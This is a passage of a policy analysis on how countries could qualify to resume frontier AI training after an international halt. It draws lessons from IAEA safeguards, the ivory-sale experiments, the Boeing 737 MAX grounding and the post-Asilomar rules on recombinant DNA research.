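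Trager and colleagues propose enforcing certification mainly through access to markets. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to those jurisdictions. Trager and colleagues suggest that enforcing these rules could be a condition of a state's own certificate. That would solve a common problem with sanctions, which is that states normally have to act together to enforce them. Under this condition, states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

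Such bans would discourage companies from moving to a country with weak rules. They would not stop companies from moving to the first country that qualifies, and might well encourage it, because everybody may buy that country's products. If the bans applied to all AI, they would also punish countries that were obeying the halt and selling only permitted models. After a halt, the bans should therefore cover only models trained above the ceiling without approval.

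A better remedy for relocation is to require two approvals for each run, one for the country where the data centre is and one for the company's home country. The parties would have to define the home country by ownership and by where the chips and model weights were when the first country opened. Otherwise, a company could change its home country by registering a new subsidiary. The parties could also bar large transfers of chips into a newly opened country for its first year, though neither rule would stop individual researchers from moving there. Inspectors would know about chip transfers in advance, because the MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves a registered chip.

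### Tests that reward what they measure

Countries will prepare for whatever the assessor checks. *Coordinated pausing* raises this concern about developers who run their own evaluations. It cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people start to aim for it.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is an index that grades rules for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The grades run from S (the highest) to D and are based on public searches. Any country with a policy specifically on agents gets at least a B. A country without one gets a C even if it has human oversight, clear responsibilities, records of what agents do and a regulator that takes action. If the right to train depended on these grades, the easiest way to raise a low grade would be to publish a policy on agents. The index wasn't designed to decide who may train, but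 any checklist that assessors can complete from public sources would have the same weakness.

Unannounced inspections and tests that change each year make it harder to prepare only for what is measured. Limits on computation are probably harder to manipulate than tests of behaviour. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer these limits for other reasons, including that computation is an objective quantity and that evaluations miss dangers nobody has thought of. They would use a broad set of capability tests only to adjust the limit, lowering it when a model reaches a known level of performance with less computation. But a limit on computation applies equally to careful and careless developers, so an assessor can't use it to determine which country is ready to resume.

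### The IAEA's broader conclusion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has awarded countries a kind of qualification for more than twenty years. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that it hasn't diverted any to weapons. After learning in the early 1990s that Iraq and North Korea had undeclared nuclear activities, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In a country that has accepted both the agreement and the protocol, the agency can also look for undeclared material. If it finds no sign of any, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities.

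The country can then move to integrated safeguards, with lighter routine inspection. At a power reactor, for example, inspectors may check spent fuel once a year instead of every quarter. Reaching this stage typically takes several years of closer scrutiny.

In 2025, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, of which 182 had comprehensive agreements and 138 of those also had an Additional Protocol, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report. The EU told the agency's board in June 2026 that 75 states had the broader conclusion and that 63 others were still being evaluated. So a little over half of the states that have accepted the protocol's wider inspections have passed. The number has not grown since 2024, when it was also 75 and Morocco received the conclusion for the first time, according to the IAEA. Of the 75 states in 2024, 71 were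 under integrated safeguards, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

Countries have to qualify for the IAEA's conclusion again each year. Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* reports that the United Arab Emirates has now received it four years running. An AI certificate should also expire after a year, since a country's chips, companies and security can change in that time.

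A country that qualifies to resume still faces inspection. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how the agency estimates the time a state would need to obtain enough material for a weapon by each possible route. The agency classes two years or less as near term and five years or more as long term, and it inspects the shorter routes more often. It bases these decisions on the state's technical abilities, its safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has reached about it, so that it can treat states differently "without discrimination".

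The same method would give much shorter times for AI. At full speed, 1,000 H100s need about three years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but 100,000 need only 12 days, so an annual visit could miss the run. The reward for qualifying also differs. A state with the broader conclusion gets fewer inspections but is still barred from building a bomb, whereas a country that qualified to resume training could begin the activity that the halt had prohibited. Its data centres would then need closer inspection than before.

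### Powerful states and blocked inspectors

Assessors might apply a lower standard to the United States or China than to New Zealand, because either of the two larger powers could end the halt by leaving the agreement if refused. Alaga and Schuett think that whoever approves a restart will need discretion, because each case involves technical and social judgements. Discretion also makes it easier for a powerful government to dispute a refusal.

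The IAEA has never applied this test to the great powers, so its record doesn't show whether inspectors would relax it for them. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have voluntary agreements, under which the agency checks only selected facilities. According to JAEA's summary for 2024, there were ten such facilities across the five countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets these states keep nuclear weapons, so certifying that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use would have little point. The United States and China have most of the AI chips, so a system that exempted them would leave out most of the danger.

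Weaker states can fail for reasons they don't control. According to the EU statement, the agency again couldn't draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevent inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. Iran's case is more mixed, because it has kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, but says talks on restarting inspections can't resume while the American president threatens new attacks. In November 2026 the agency reported that it couldn't confirm that Iran hadn't diverted declared material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The UN Security Council once asked for a report as soon as the agency reached the broader conclusion for Iran, in a resolution reprinted by the James Martin Center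 for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

If country A can't qualify to resume until inspectors have visited its data centres, a rival, country B, could delay it by threatening the sites or by refusing visas to inspectors who have to travel through B's territory. The parties to the agreement could let A qualify on older evidence when someone else had blocked the visit, but A would then have a reason to stage the obstruction itself. They could also move the chips to a third country that inspectors could reach, if A agreed.

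## Reopening country by country in the ivory trade and with the Boeing 737 MAX

Governments have lifted near-worldwide halts for some countries before others. Two well-documented cases are the ban on the international ivory trade and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner.

### The first ivory sale

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) banned international trade in African elephant ivory in 1989, but left trade within each country to its own government. Several southern African countries with healthy herds kept collecting tusks from elephants that died naturally or that rangers shot as dangerous, and they wanted to sell the tusks.

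In 1997, CITES members agreed to let Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe sell stockpiled ivory to Japan as an experiment. CITES's *Decision 10.1 Part A* (1999) required each seller to correct faults that experts had found in its controls, cooperate with other countries' police and spend the proceeds on elephant conservation. It also required the treaty's Standing Committee to agree on a way to stop the trade again if a seller broke these conditions or if legal sales led to more poaching.

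CITES inspectors visited all four countries in November 1998. Police guarded Namibia's storerooms around the clock, and a database covered every tusk. Zimbabwe's wildlife department had gone years without filling vacancies but was hiring again, and the inspectors were satisfied that it took protection seriously. Botswana had computerised its older paper records, destroyed the originals and then lost many of the computer records, so the inspectors couldn't verify the origin of any tusk that had arrived before 30 October 1996.

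In February 1999, the Standing Committee cleared Namibia to ship 13.8 tonnes and Zimbabwe 20 tonnes from 18 March, according to the University of Pennsylvania African Studies Center. Botswana, which had the largest quota at 25.3 tonnes, had to wait. Inspectors returned the same month and found only two remaining faults, both in its paperwork. CITES's *Verification of Compliance with the Precautionary Undertakings* (1999) records that the committee's chairman let Botswana take part once it had corrected them. All three countries held their auctions in April, so Botswana lost nothing by qualifying later. Japanese dealers bought about 50 tonnes for some $5 million, and inspectors checked the seals on the crates when they reached Japan.

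The plan for stopping the ivory trade was incomplete because nobody had measured poaching systematically before the sale. Inspectors could tell whether a seller had broken the rules, but they had no baseline for judging whether poaching had risen. Likewise, if a rise in incidents is supposed to stop a country's AI training again, somebody has to start counting incidents before that country resumes.

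### The second sale and its buyers

CITES agreed in principle to another sale in 2002, on condition that a new monitoring programme first collected baseline data on poaching. In 2006 the Standing Committee found the data incomplete and held the sale back, according to Scoop's *UN-Backed Treaty Suspends Ivory Exports Due To Deficient Monitoring Of Poaching*. The committee approved Japan as a buyer the same year.

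China's approval took longer. A CITES team judged its registration system "demonstrably effective" in 2005, but the committee refused to approve China, which was a major destination for illegal ivory. China's request failed again in 2007 on a six-to-six vote, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–18 July 2008* (2008) describes as a deferral. The committee approved China in July 2008, after inspectors had visited again and found no irregularities. *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?* (Hsiang and Sekar, 2016) reports that conditions had been similar a year earlier, so politics probably influenced the change as much as new evidence did.

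In 2007, members allowed the sellers to sell more ivory and added Zimbabwe to the list, but the same countries also had to accept a nine-year moratorium on making new proposals. The auctions took place in October and November 2008. The table compares the 1999 quotas with the quantities sold in 2008, which come from CITES's *Report on the One-Off Ivory Sale in Southern African Countries* (2009).

| Seller | Quota in 1999 (tonnes) | Sold in 2008 (tonnes) |
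|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 25.3 | 43.2 |
| Namibia | 13.8 | 7.5 |
| Zimbabwe | 20.0 | 3.8 |
| South Africa | None | 50.9 |
| Total | 59.1 | 105.4 |

The 2008 sales raised about $15.5 million. Hsiang and Sekar put China's purchases at 62 tonnes and Japan's at 45, which together slightly exceed the sellers' total. Stiles gives a lower total of 101.8 tonnes in *CITES–approved ivory sales and elephant poaching*.

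### Whether the 2008 sale increased poaching

Supporters expected legal ivory to take customers away from poachers. Hsiang and Sekar describe two ways it could increase poaching instead. Legal sales might increase demand by making ivory respectable to buy again, and they might help smugglers pass off poached ivory as legal.

Their model can be simplified by assuming that supply and demand respond equally strongly to price. Suppose governments sell *Q* tonnes legally, and each legal tonne creates *a* tonnes of extra demand for illegal ivory and leads smugglers to offer *b* tonnes more at any given price. Illegal supply then changes by

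(a + b − 1) × Q / 2.

If *a* and *b* are zero, a legal sale of 100 tonnes reduces illegal supply by 50 tonnes. If both are 0.6, illegal supply rises by 10 tonnes. The size of the sale affects how large the change is but not its direction, so in this model a smaller sale would not prevent the harm.

Hsiang and Sekar tested the idea with data from the new monitoring programme, in which field workers count dead elephants and record how many died illegally. They used 562 yearly observations from 77 sites in 38 countries, covering 2003 to 2013. Their main equation for the illegal share *S* at a site in year *t* is

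S = μ + θt + (β + θ′t)P + error,

where μ is the site's own average level, θ is the trend before 2008 and θ′ is the change in that trend. *P* is 0 before 2008 and 1 afterwards, so β measures any sudden jump in 2008.

They estimated that the illegal share of elephant deaths, S, jumped by 0.13 (standard error 0.05) from an average of 0.34 before the sale. To convert this share into a number of illegal deaths, they multiplied the number of legal deaths by S/(1 − S). The average site had about 13.6 legal deaths in 2007, which implies 7.0 illegal ones. In 2008 it had 13.1 legal deaths, which at a share of 0.47 implies 11.6 illegal ones, a rise of 66%. They also estimated that ivory smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71%.

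The timing doesn't fit as well as the estimate suggests. CITES approved China in July 2008, but the published data are annual, and CITES didn't give Hsiang and Sekar the monthly figures. If poachers reacted only after the announcement, the illegal share in the second half of the year must have risen by about twice the annual jump. The ivory didn't reach China until March 2009, so traders couldn't have used it to disguise poached tusks in 2008, and any effect that year must have come from people acting on the news.

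CITES's technical advisers rejected the study in *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016). They argued that poaching had been rising gradually since 2006, apart from a dip in 2009, and that other causes were possible, such as the financial crisis. Their main statistical objection was that the study gave a site with three carcasses as much weight as one with a hundred. They expected the jump to disappear if sites with more carcasses were given more weight.

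Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species*, replied that they had tried this and found a jump of 0.128 instead of 0.129. The advisers wanted to weight sites by the number of carcasses each year. Hsiang and Sekar used each site's average over the whole period, because extra poaching produces extra carcasses, so annual counts would give the worst years more weight. They also found no similar jump in 2008 in the poaching of rhinos, tigers or leopards, or in Chinese purchases of gold and diamonds.

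A second group of economists, Do, Levchenko and Ma, reached the opposite result with the same data in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*. They found the jump only at small sites, where one doubtful carcass can change the illegal share substantially. At a site with three dead elephants, reclassifying one raises the share from a third to two-thirds. Reclassifying seven carcasses at the smallest sites, out of nearly 1,000 found across all sites in 2008, made the jump statistically insignificant. Seven large sites accounted for more than half of the illegal deaths in the data.

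Do and colleagues also found no marked change in ivory prices in 2008. This is weaker evidence, because higher demand raises prices and easier smuggling lowers them, so prices could stay flat while poaching increased. According to Development Impact's *Weekly links September 30*, Hsiang and Sekar blamed coding and statistical errors for the difference between the studies and said their result also held at large sites.

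The dispute is still open, but none of these analyses found the fall in poaching that supporters had predicted. Stiles had asked hundreds of ivory dealers, craftsmen and shop owners about the 1999 sale, and almost all who knew of it said it had not affected demand. He attributed the growing trade to rising incomes in Asia. His evidence predates 2008, so it cannot show what happened afterward.

CITES members have not approved another ivory sale of this kind. In late 2025 they rejected a Namibian proposal by 81 votes to 22, with 14 abstentions (Steynberg and Smit, *CITES votes no to Namibia's ivory, rhino horn trade proposal*). At the same conference they reopened limited trade in saiga antelope for Kazakhstan alone, because its herds had recovered (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 23 November*, 2025). The treaty therefore still allows reopening by country, but only with a two-thirds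 majority.

### How traders laundered ivory

Evidence that traders misused the legal market doesn't depend on the estimate for 2008. China required a photo identity card for every legal carving larger than a trinket. A 2012 account that Hsiang and Sekar quote describes dealers who sold a carving, kept its card and reused the card for a carving made from smuggled ivory. Many carvings had similar designs and the photographs were tiny, so the cards themselves became valuable and people traded them.

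A developer in a country still under a halt could similarly train a model in secret and claim that it came from a country that had resumed. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of each licensed model's weights, which would be much harder to reuse than a small photograph. But even slight further training changes the weights, so a new fingerprint wouldn't prove that a model was illegal. Inspectors would need a record connecting each new version to its licensed original, and would have to check that the developer had declared enough computation to produce it.

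### Grounding the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes within five months. The first, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 157. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the design, at first maintained that the aircraft was airworthy. On 13 March, shortly after Canada, it grounded the aircraft, citing new evidence that linked the two crashes.

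Boeing changed the software so that it compared two sensors, acted only once per event and never overpowered the pilot. The FAA approved the changes in November 2020 and required new pilot training, including time in a simulator. Other regulators made their own decisions.

| Regulator | Grounded | Cleared | Weeks after the FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 | 0 |
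| Brazil | 13 March 2019 | 25 November 2020 | 1 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 18 January 2021 | 9 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 | 10 |
| India | 12 March 2019 | 26 August 2021 | 40 |
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 | 54 |

Airlines didn't always resume flights as soon as the plane was cleared. The Brazilian airline Gol carried passengers on 9 December 2020, almost three weeks before any American airline. Chinese airlines waited more than a year after clearance, until China Southern resumed passenger flights in January 2023.

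### Why regulators stopped relying on the FAA

Before the crashes, regulators usually accepted much of the work done by the authority in the manufacturer's home country. This saved them from repeating thousands of tests, but it depended on the home authority doing its job. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees. A review panel with members from nine foreign authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA.

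The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore insisted on its own design review, and EASA and the Canadian regulator each carried out their own test flights. They accepted Boeing's main changes but added conditions. Both allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by cutting power to the device that shakes the control column, because the shaking had distracted the crews in the accidents. EASA also temporarily banned autopilot use for certain high-precision landings.

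These additions were small compared with the changes all the regulators shared. The separate reviews probably did more for confidence in the aircraft than for its design. In Europe they delayed its return by only ten weeks, because EASA had worked alongside the FAA throughout. If states let each country qualify to resume AI training, foreign assessors could likewise start their reviews before the home regulator finished its own.

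China's delay is harder to explain on technical grounds. Its regulator had asked for approved design changes, proper pilot training and clear findings about the accidents, and other countries had accepted all three earlier. But China was also in a trade dispute with the United States, and pandemic restrictions had reduced its airlines' need for aircraft. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered. A regulator that wants to delay for political reasons can always ask for more evidence, so a treaty that allowed separate national checks on AI would need to set a deadline for objections and require reasons for them.

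### Where the comparison with AI training fails

Reopening early gave no compounding advantage in either case. Namibia was among the first countries allowed to sell ivory in 1999, yet it sold only 7.5 tonnes in 2008, because selling tusks doesn't produce more of them. An airline that gets its 737 MAXs back a year early saves fuel and can carry more passengers, but it can't use the planes to develop better aircraft. Its rivals can also fly other models in the meantime.

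With AI, the same delays could be decisive. About 26 months passed between American clearance of the 737 MAX and its return to passenger service in China. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, a country that resumed training 26 months before a rival would have systems that could handle tasks about 90 times as long as the rival's could. Even a ten-week lead, the length of Europe's delay, would let its systems handle tasks about 1.5 times as long.

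Aviation regulators could also protect their own territory while they waited. EASA kept foreign airlines' 737 MAXs out of European airspace until it was satisfied they were safe, so early American flights put nobody over Europe at risk. Delaying AI training at home does not protect a country from a dangerous model trained elsewhere.

China chose to keep its own airlines waiting to fly the 737 MAX again, and could end the delay whenever it liked. Under a staggered resumption of AI training, other governments could keep a country waiting while a rival pulled ahead. The ivory and aircraft cases offer little evidence about whether a powerful state would accept that.

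## How countries resumed recombinant DNA research after Asilomar

In 1974, biologists agreed to postpone some experiments with a new technique for moving genes between species. Countries then let the work restart at different times and under different safety rules. This case is closer to a halt on AI training than the ivory and aircraft cases are, because researchers build on their own results and an early start could lead to a lasting advantage.

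### The technique and the feared hazards

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. *A Scientific Race* (Gil, 1978) explains how they do this. Enzymes cut DNA at specific sites, leaving "sticky" ends to which researchers can attach a gene from another species. They insert the gene into a plasmid, a ring of DNA that passes between bacteria. The plasmid carries the gene into a bacterium, which makes many copies of it. The bacterium may also use the gene to make the protein it encodes, such as a human hormone.

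The usual bacterium was *E. coli*, which worried some of the scientists doing the work. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. A gene for antibiotic resistance, or part of a cancer-causing virus, might therefore spread from a laboratory to people, animals or plants.

In July 1974, a committee of eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter in the journal *Science*. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid. Researchers who wanted to put other animal DNA into bacteria could go ahead, but the committee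 urged them to think carefully first. It acknowledged that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

No government had ordered the halt, and many scientists protested. The US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* nevertheless describes the halt as "universally observed". Few people could yet do the experiments, which must have helped. In France, for example, the biologist Philippe Kourilsky had applied for a grant for such work a month before the letter appeared. *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell, 1984) reports that the funding body gave him the money but asked him not to use it for genetic manipulation. Kourilsky then contacted the ten or so other French scientists likely to want to do such research, and together they asked for a system of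 control.

### Matching containment to risk

About 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether the pause should end. They agreed that most of the work should proceed if the precautions matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) distinguishes two kinds of precaution. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory with equipment such as filters and air locks. Biological containment uses weakened bacteria and plasmids that can't survive or spread outside the laboratory.

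| Risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Copying purified DNA that has a known, non-toxic function | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Copying random pieces of DNA from warm-blooded animals | Air pressure below that outside, gloves, weakened bacteria |
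| High | Making a very virulent human pathogen resistant to another drug | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |
| Too dangerous for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens | None considered sufficient |

The conference replaced a general stop with a restart whose terms depended on the experiment. A laboratory in any country could begin the safest work almost immediately and do riskier work once it had the facilities. The participants expected to impose the strictest precautions at first and to revise them "upward or downward" with experience. They also hoped that countries would match precautions to risks consistently, but the conference had no power to make them.

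### Different rules in different countries

Britain had begun reviewing the techniques before Asilomar. A working party under Lord Ashby published its report in January 1975. The education secretary told Parliament that August that the report had concluded the techniques should continue under rigorous safeguards (Hansard 1975). The government then asked a second group, under Sir Robert Williams, to write a code of practice. On that group's advice, ministers created the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG) in late 1976. GMAG examined each laboratory proposal and advised on the precautions it needed.

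In the United States, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds most medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They set levels of biological containment and four levels of physical containment, from P1, which was close to ordinary good practice, to P4, for the most dangerous permitted work. The American system relied more than the British one on local committees and weakened bacteria. The European Molecular Biology Organisation (EMBO), an association of scientists, compared the two systems and found that even the lowest British category required stricter physical containment than P1 or P2.

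In October 1976 the European Science Foundation, whose members were research councils and academies, recommended that European states adopt the British code. Its advisers warned countries not to mix the British and American systems, partly because a country could choose the weaker half of each. Several countries mixed them anyway, including Australia, which took its physical containment rules from Britain and its biological containment rules from the United States, apparently choosing the stricter half of each.

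| Country | Steps towards a restart | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| France | Control commission in June 1975, own guidelines in December 1977 | A second committee for ethical and legal questions |
| Canada | Own guidelines by February 1977 | Six physical levels and three biological ones |
| West Germany | Own guidelines in February 1978 | Used the Asilomar rules first, then the American ones |
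| Netherlands | Commission in early 1976, still in dispute in 1981 | Probably the world's toughest guidelines |
| Japan | Scientific committee in 1975, own guidelines later | Scientists advised against public funding before a ruling on safety |
| Soviet Union | National guidelines by 1980 | Inspectors had legal power to stop work |

The table follows Russell, who surveyed 32 countries. Many of the countries that started later had hardly any laboratories ready to do the work, so their later dates don't always mean they lost time. Japan debated the risks at length, and its advisers considered them alongside wider questions about science and society. Even so, by May 1980 it had more laboratories in the field than any country except the United States and Britain. Its caution evidently hadn't kept it out of the field, although it also had a strong industry in older biological methods to build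 on.

Delay more clearly harmed research in the Netherlands. After trade unions and left-wing parties lobbied against the research, the government ignored its own commission's advice and asked scientists for "the greatest possible restraint". Nearly all Dutch researchers either worked with recombinant DNA that others had isolated and purified abroad or went to foreign laboratories themselves. The restrictions on the two lowest levels of containment eased only after a change of government.

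Most countries enforced their rules by controlling research grants, so industry often complied only voluntarily. The NIH wanted its guidelines to apply to American institutions' work abroad, but an American scientist broke them by experimenting on patients in Israel and Italy. If an international AI agreement covered companies' foreign data centres but its only penalty were the loss of public money, companies that didn't need the money could likewise choose whether to comply.

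A country also needed a suitable building. When EMBO's members asked for a high-containment laboratory in Heidelberg, Britain opposed it and offered Porton Down, its germ warfare research site. Others doubted that scientists would want to work there. Heidelberg eventually got a P4 laboratory of about 700 square feet (65 square metres), open to researchers from across Europe. After an AI halt, states that lacked a sufficiently secure data centre could also share one, though they would have to trust the host with their models.

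### The local moratorium in Cambridge

Some research that had national permission still faced local restrictions. Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city council held public hearings in June and July 1976, just as the NIH published its guidelines. The council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It covered only P3 and P4 experiments, so Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could continue with safer ones.

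The city extended the moratorium by three months and asked a board of citizens to study the risks, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts. The board recommended letting the research continue with some local precautions added to the federal ones. The council agreed unanimously in February 1977. Even Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted in favour, The Harvard Crimson reported at the time. The ordinance's requirements included that each institution write a procedures manual.

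Cambridge's moratorium led at least one scientist, Lydia Villa-Komaroff, to move. She was about to begin postdoctoral research at Harvard but instead spent a year at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her experiments there failed one after another, according to *Lydia Villa-Komaroff Learned in the Lab*, a profile by the American Society for Cell Biology. She credits that year's lessons for her group's later success with insulin, which took six months. The moratorium therefore delayed research in Cambridge without stopping it elsewhere, since scientists who could move to another state were free to continue.

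The same could happen after an AI halt if a country qualified to resume but a city or province refused to let a data centre operate. A national restart date set by treaty would not remove that delay, and other governments might not believe that the delay was only local.

### The insulin race

In the 1970s, people with diabetes used insulin from pigs or cows, which was in limited supply and caused reactions in some patients. Bacteria carrying the human insulin gene could make as much insulin as anyone needed. The American drug company Eli Lilly had contracts with teams working on this method, and critics asked whether the prospect of money and a Nobel Prize was leading scientists to take shortcuts. Walter Gilbert, who led the Harvard group, told Gil that he liked to rush and that competition probably improved the work.

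Gilbert's group started from natural genes. In July 1978, while still using MIT's P3 laboratory, it produced bacteria that made rat proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Work with human genes required stricter containment, so the group took what Gilbert calls "a laboratory in a kit" to Porton Down in England. In an interview for the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA*, he says they chose Porton Down because they could use a P4 laboratory there. They changed all their clothes, showered on the way in and out, and kept gas masks ready in case an alarm went off and they had to sterilise the whole place.

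After a month, the Harvard team had not copied the human insulin gene. Chira (1978) reports in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* that a trace of dry rat DNA on a glass tube or gel plate had contaminated the human material, so the scientists ended up with the rat insulin gene they had already copied. The P4 precautions could contain dangerous organisms but didn't remove the DNA that the team had brought from its own lab. Harvard's biohazards officer afterwards told researchers to clean their glassware with acid.

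Chira gives a different reason for the trip, reporting that only Britain allowed the experiment because its regulations were less strict. Both accounts may be right, since Britain could have had an available laboratory and fewer obstacles to using it. But the group had to leave the country partly to find enough safety precautions, and its month of showers and alarms is poor evidence that it was trying to avoid them.

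The winning team came from Genentech, a young Californian company, and the City of Hope medical centre. Its chemists built an artificial copy of the human insulin gene in two short segments and inserted them separately into bacteria. The bacteria made the two parts of insulin inside larger proteins that protected them, and the researchers then joined the parts in the right shape. They succeeded in August 1978, the same month as Harvard's trip to England.

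Genentech also faced lighter rules than the Harvard researchers, who "were hampered by more extensive legal restrictions" because they used cloned natural genes, according to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*. The Asilomar statement had already separated the two methods. It put purified DNA with a known, harmless function in the low-risk group, and random pieces of DNA from warm-blooded animals in the moderate-risk group because they might contain hidden viruses. A gene that chemists had assembled piece by piece contained only what they had put there, so the lighter treatment had a scientific basis.

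The rules probably affected who won, but how much is unclear. Harvard's team might have succeeded earlier if it could have worked at home, or it might have failed there for the same reason. Gilbert also told Gil that Genentech's method was inefficient and would only work for small genes, whereas his own could make proteins of any size. Losing this race did not keep him out of the industry, as he later helped found Biogen, another leading biotechnology company.

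Rules after an AI halt could steer developers in a similar way. If the parties raised the ceiling for one training method first, companies would move staff and chips to that method. This would be useful if the method were safer, as synthetic DNA seemed to be, but harmful if it were merely easier for inspectors to measure and developers could still use other methods in secret.

Harvard's own P3 laboratory opened on 31 October 1978, 28 months after the NIH guidelines. When Harvard could resume P3 work depended on construction as much as on permission, and it would have waited longer without MIT's laboratory. Because of the overhang, AI developers would probably have the capacity to resume training before they had permission.

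### Why countries relaxed their rules

Countries loosened most of these controls within a few years. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016, first printed in 1996), the historian of science Susan Wright argues that social interests settled the issue in Britain and the United States, and rejects the view that scientists had simply solved the safety problem. She names the interests of governments, multinational corporations, genetic engineering companies, scientists and parts of the public. Such interests could work partly through competition between countries. If one country relaxes its rules, companies and scientists elsewhere can tell their own governments that they are falling behind.

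According to Russell, national guidelines tended to become more alike, but often only because the stricter countries loosened theirs. By 1980, Australia had relaxed its rules in line with the American and British ones. Sweden had planned to use the British guidelines, but by then it was using the American ones, which had become less strict than Britain's.

The alternative explanation is that scientists had learned the risk was smaller than they had feared. A British minister told Parliament in 1984 that a growing number of experts believed that the hazards, "though real, are less than had been feared", according to Hansard's *Genetic manipulation advisory group*. If experts everywhere read the same results, countries would relax their rules together even without rivalry. National committees did follow each other's documents closely, so Russell's pattern fits this explanation too.

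Some scientists tested the risks directly. In 1977, EMBO's advisory committee proposed an experiment in which scientists would put the genes of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and then give the bacteria to as many as a thousand mice. Scientists ran the experiment at Porton Down, under the highest British level of containment, and finished in 1980. The United States had already loosened its guidelines by then, so this result can't have caused the first relaxation, although other evidence may have. The committee consisted entirely of scientists interested in using the technique, who had the right expertise to design the test but also a stake in its result.

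Evidence and competition can also work together. Suppose a government thinks a safety rule prevents harm worth *H* and costs its own laboratories *C*. Once rivals relax, the rule costs a further *K* in lost staff, discoveries and patents. The government then keeps the rule only if

H > C + K.

Suppose H is 12, C is 6 and K is 5. If rivals relax, the government still keeps the rule, because H is more than C + K, which is 11. If rivals stay strict but new evidence reduces H to 8, it also keeps the rule, because 8 is more than 6. The government drops the rule only if both happen, because 8 is less than 11. An outsider who saw only the rule change couldn't tell how much each cause had contributed.

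Neither shared evidence nor industry pressure fully explains the Dutch case. Dutch officials had the same evidence as everyone else, and Dutch industry complained about the rules, yet the country remained unusually strict into the 1980s. Domestic politics could evidently outweigh both pressures for years, at least in a small country.

If the British experts were right about the hazards, relaxing the rules on recombinant DNA did little harm. But governments would have faced the same competitive pressure to relax them if the hazards had been as bad as Berg's committee feared. States that resume AI training under separate national rules could guard against this pressure by agreeing on minimum rules that no country may weaken on its own.

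### How gene research differed from frontier training

Recombinant DNA research was cheap. A group that could carry its laboratory onto a passenger plane could move wherever the rules and buildings suited it, and inspectors could not have found every group in the world by looking for its equipment. Russell contrasts this kind of work with "big" science such as nuclear energy, which needs large organisations and heavy government involvement. Frontier training resembles nuclear energy more in this respect, so a halt should be easier to verify. Because frontier training is expensive, a country without chips also can't catch up just by copying another country's guidelines, as Japan and Sweden could in recombinant DNA research.

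Scientists also led the process. They raised the alarm about their own experiments, wrote most of the rules and sat on nearly every national committee. The Australian Academy of Science relied on voluntary compliance because the researchers were few and easy to identify, so colleagues could put pressure on anyone who broke the rules. AI researchers have also called for restraint, but the companies that employ them make the decisions about large training runs and answer to investors and governments.

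The research had little direct military value at that stage, even though Gilbert's experiment took place at a military site. When the Netherlands fell behind, it lost some industrial opportunities and its scientists had to travel, but no rival gained a weapon from the delay. A government that feared military AI would have a stronger reason to copy a rival's looser rules before anyone knew whether they were safe.

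## Phased sanctions relief under the Iran nuclear deal

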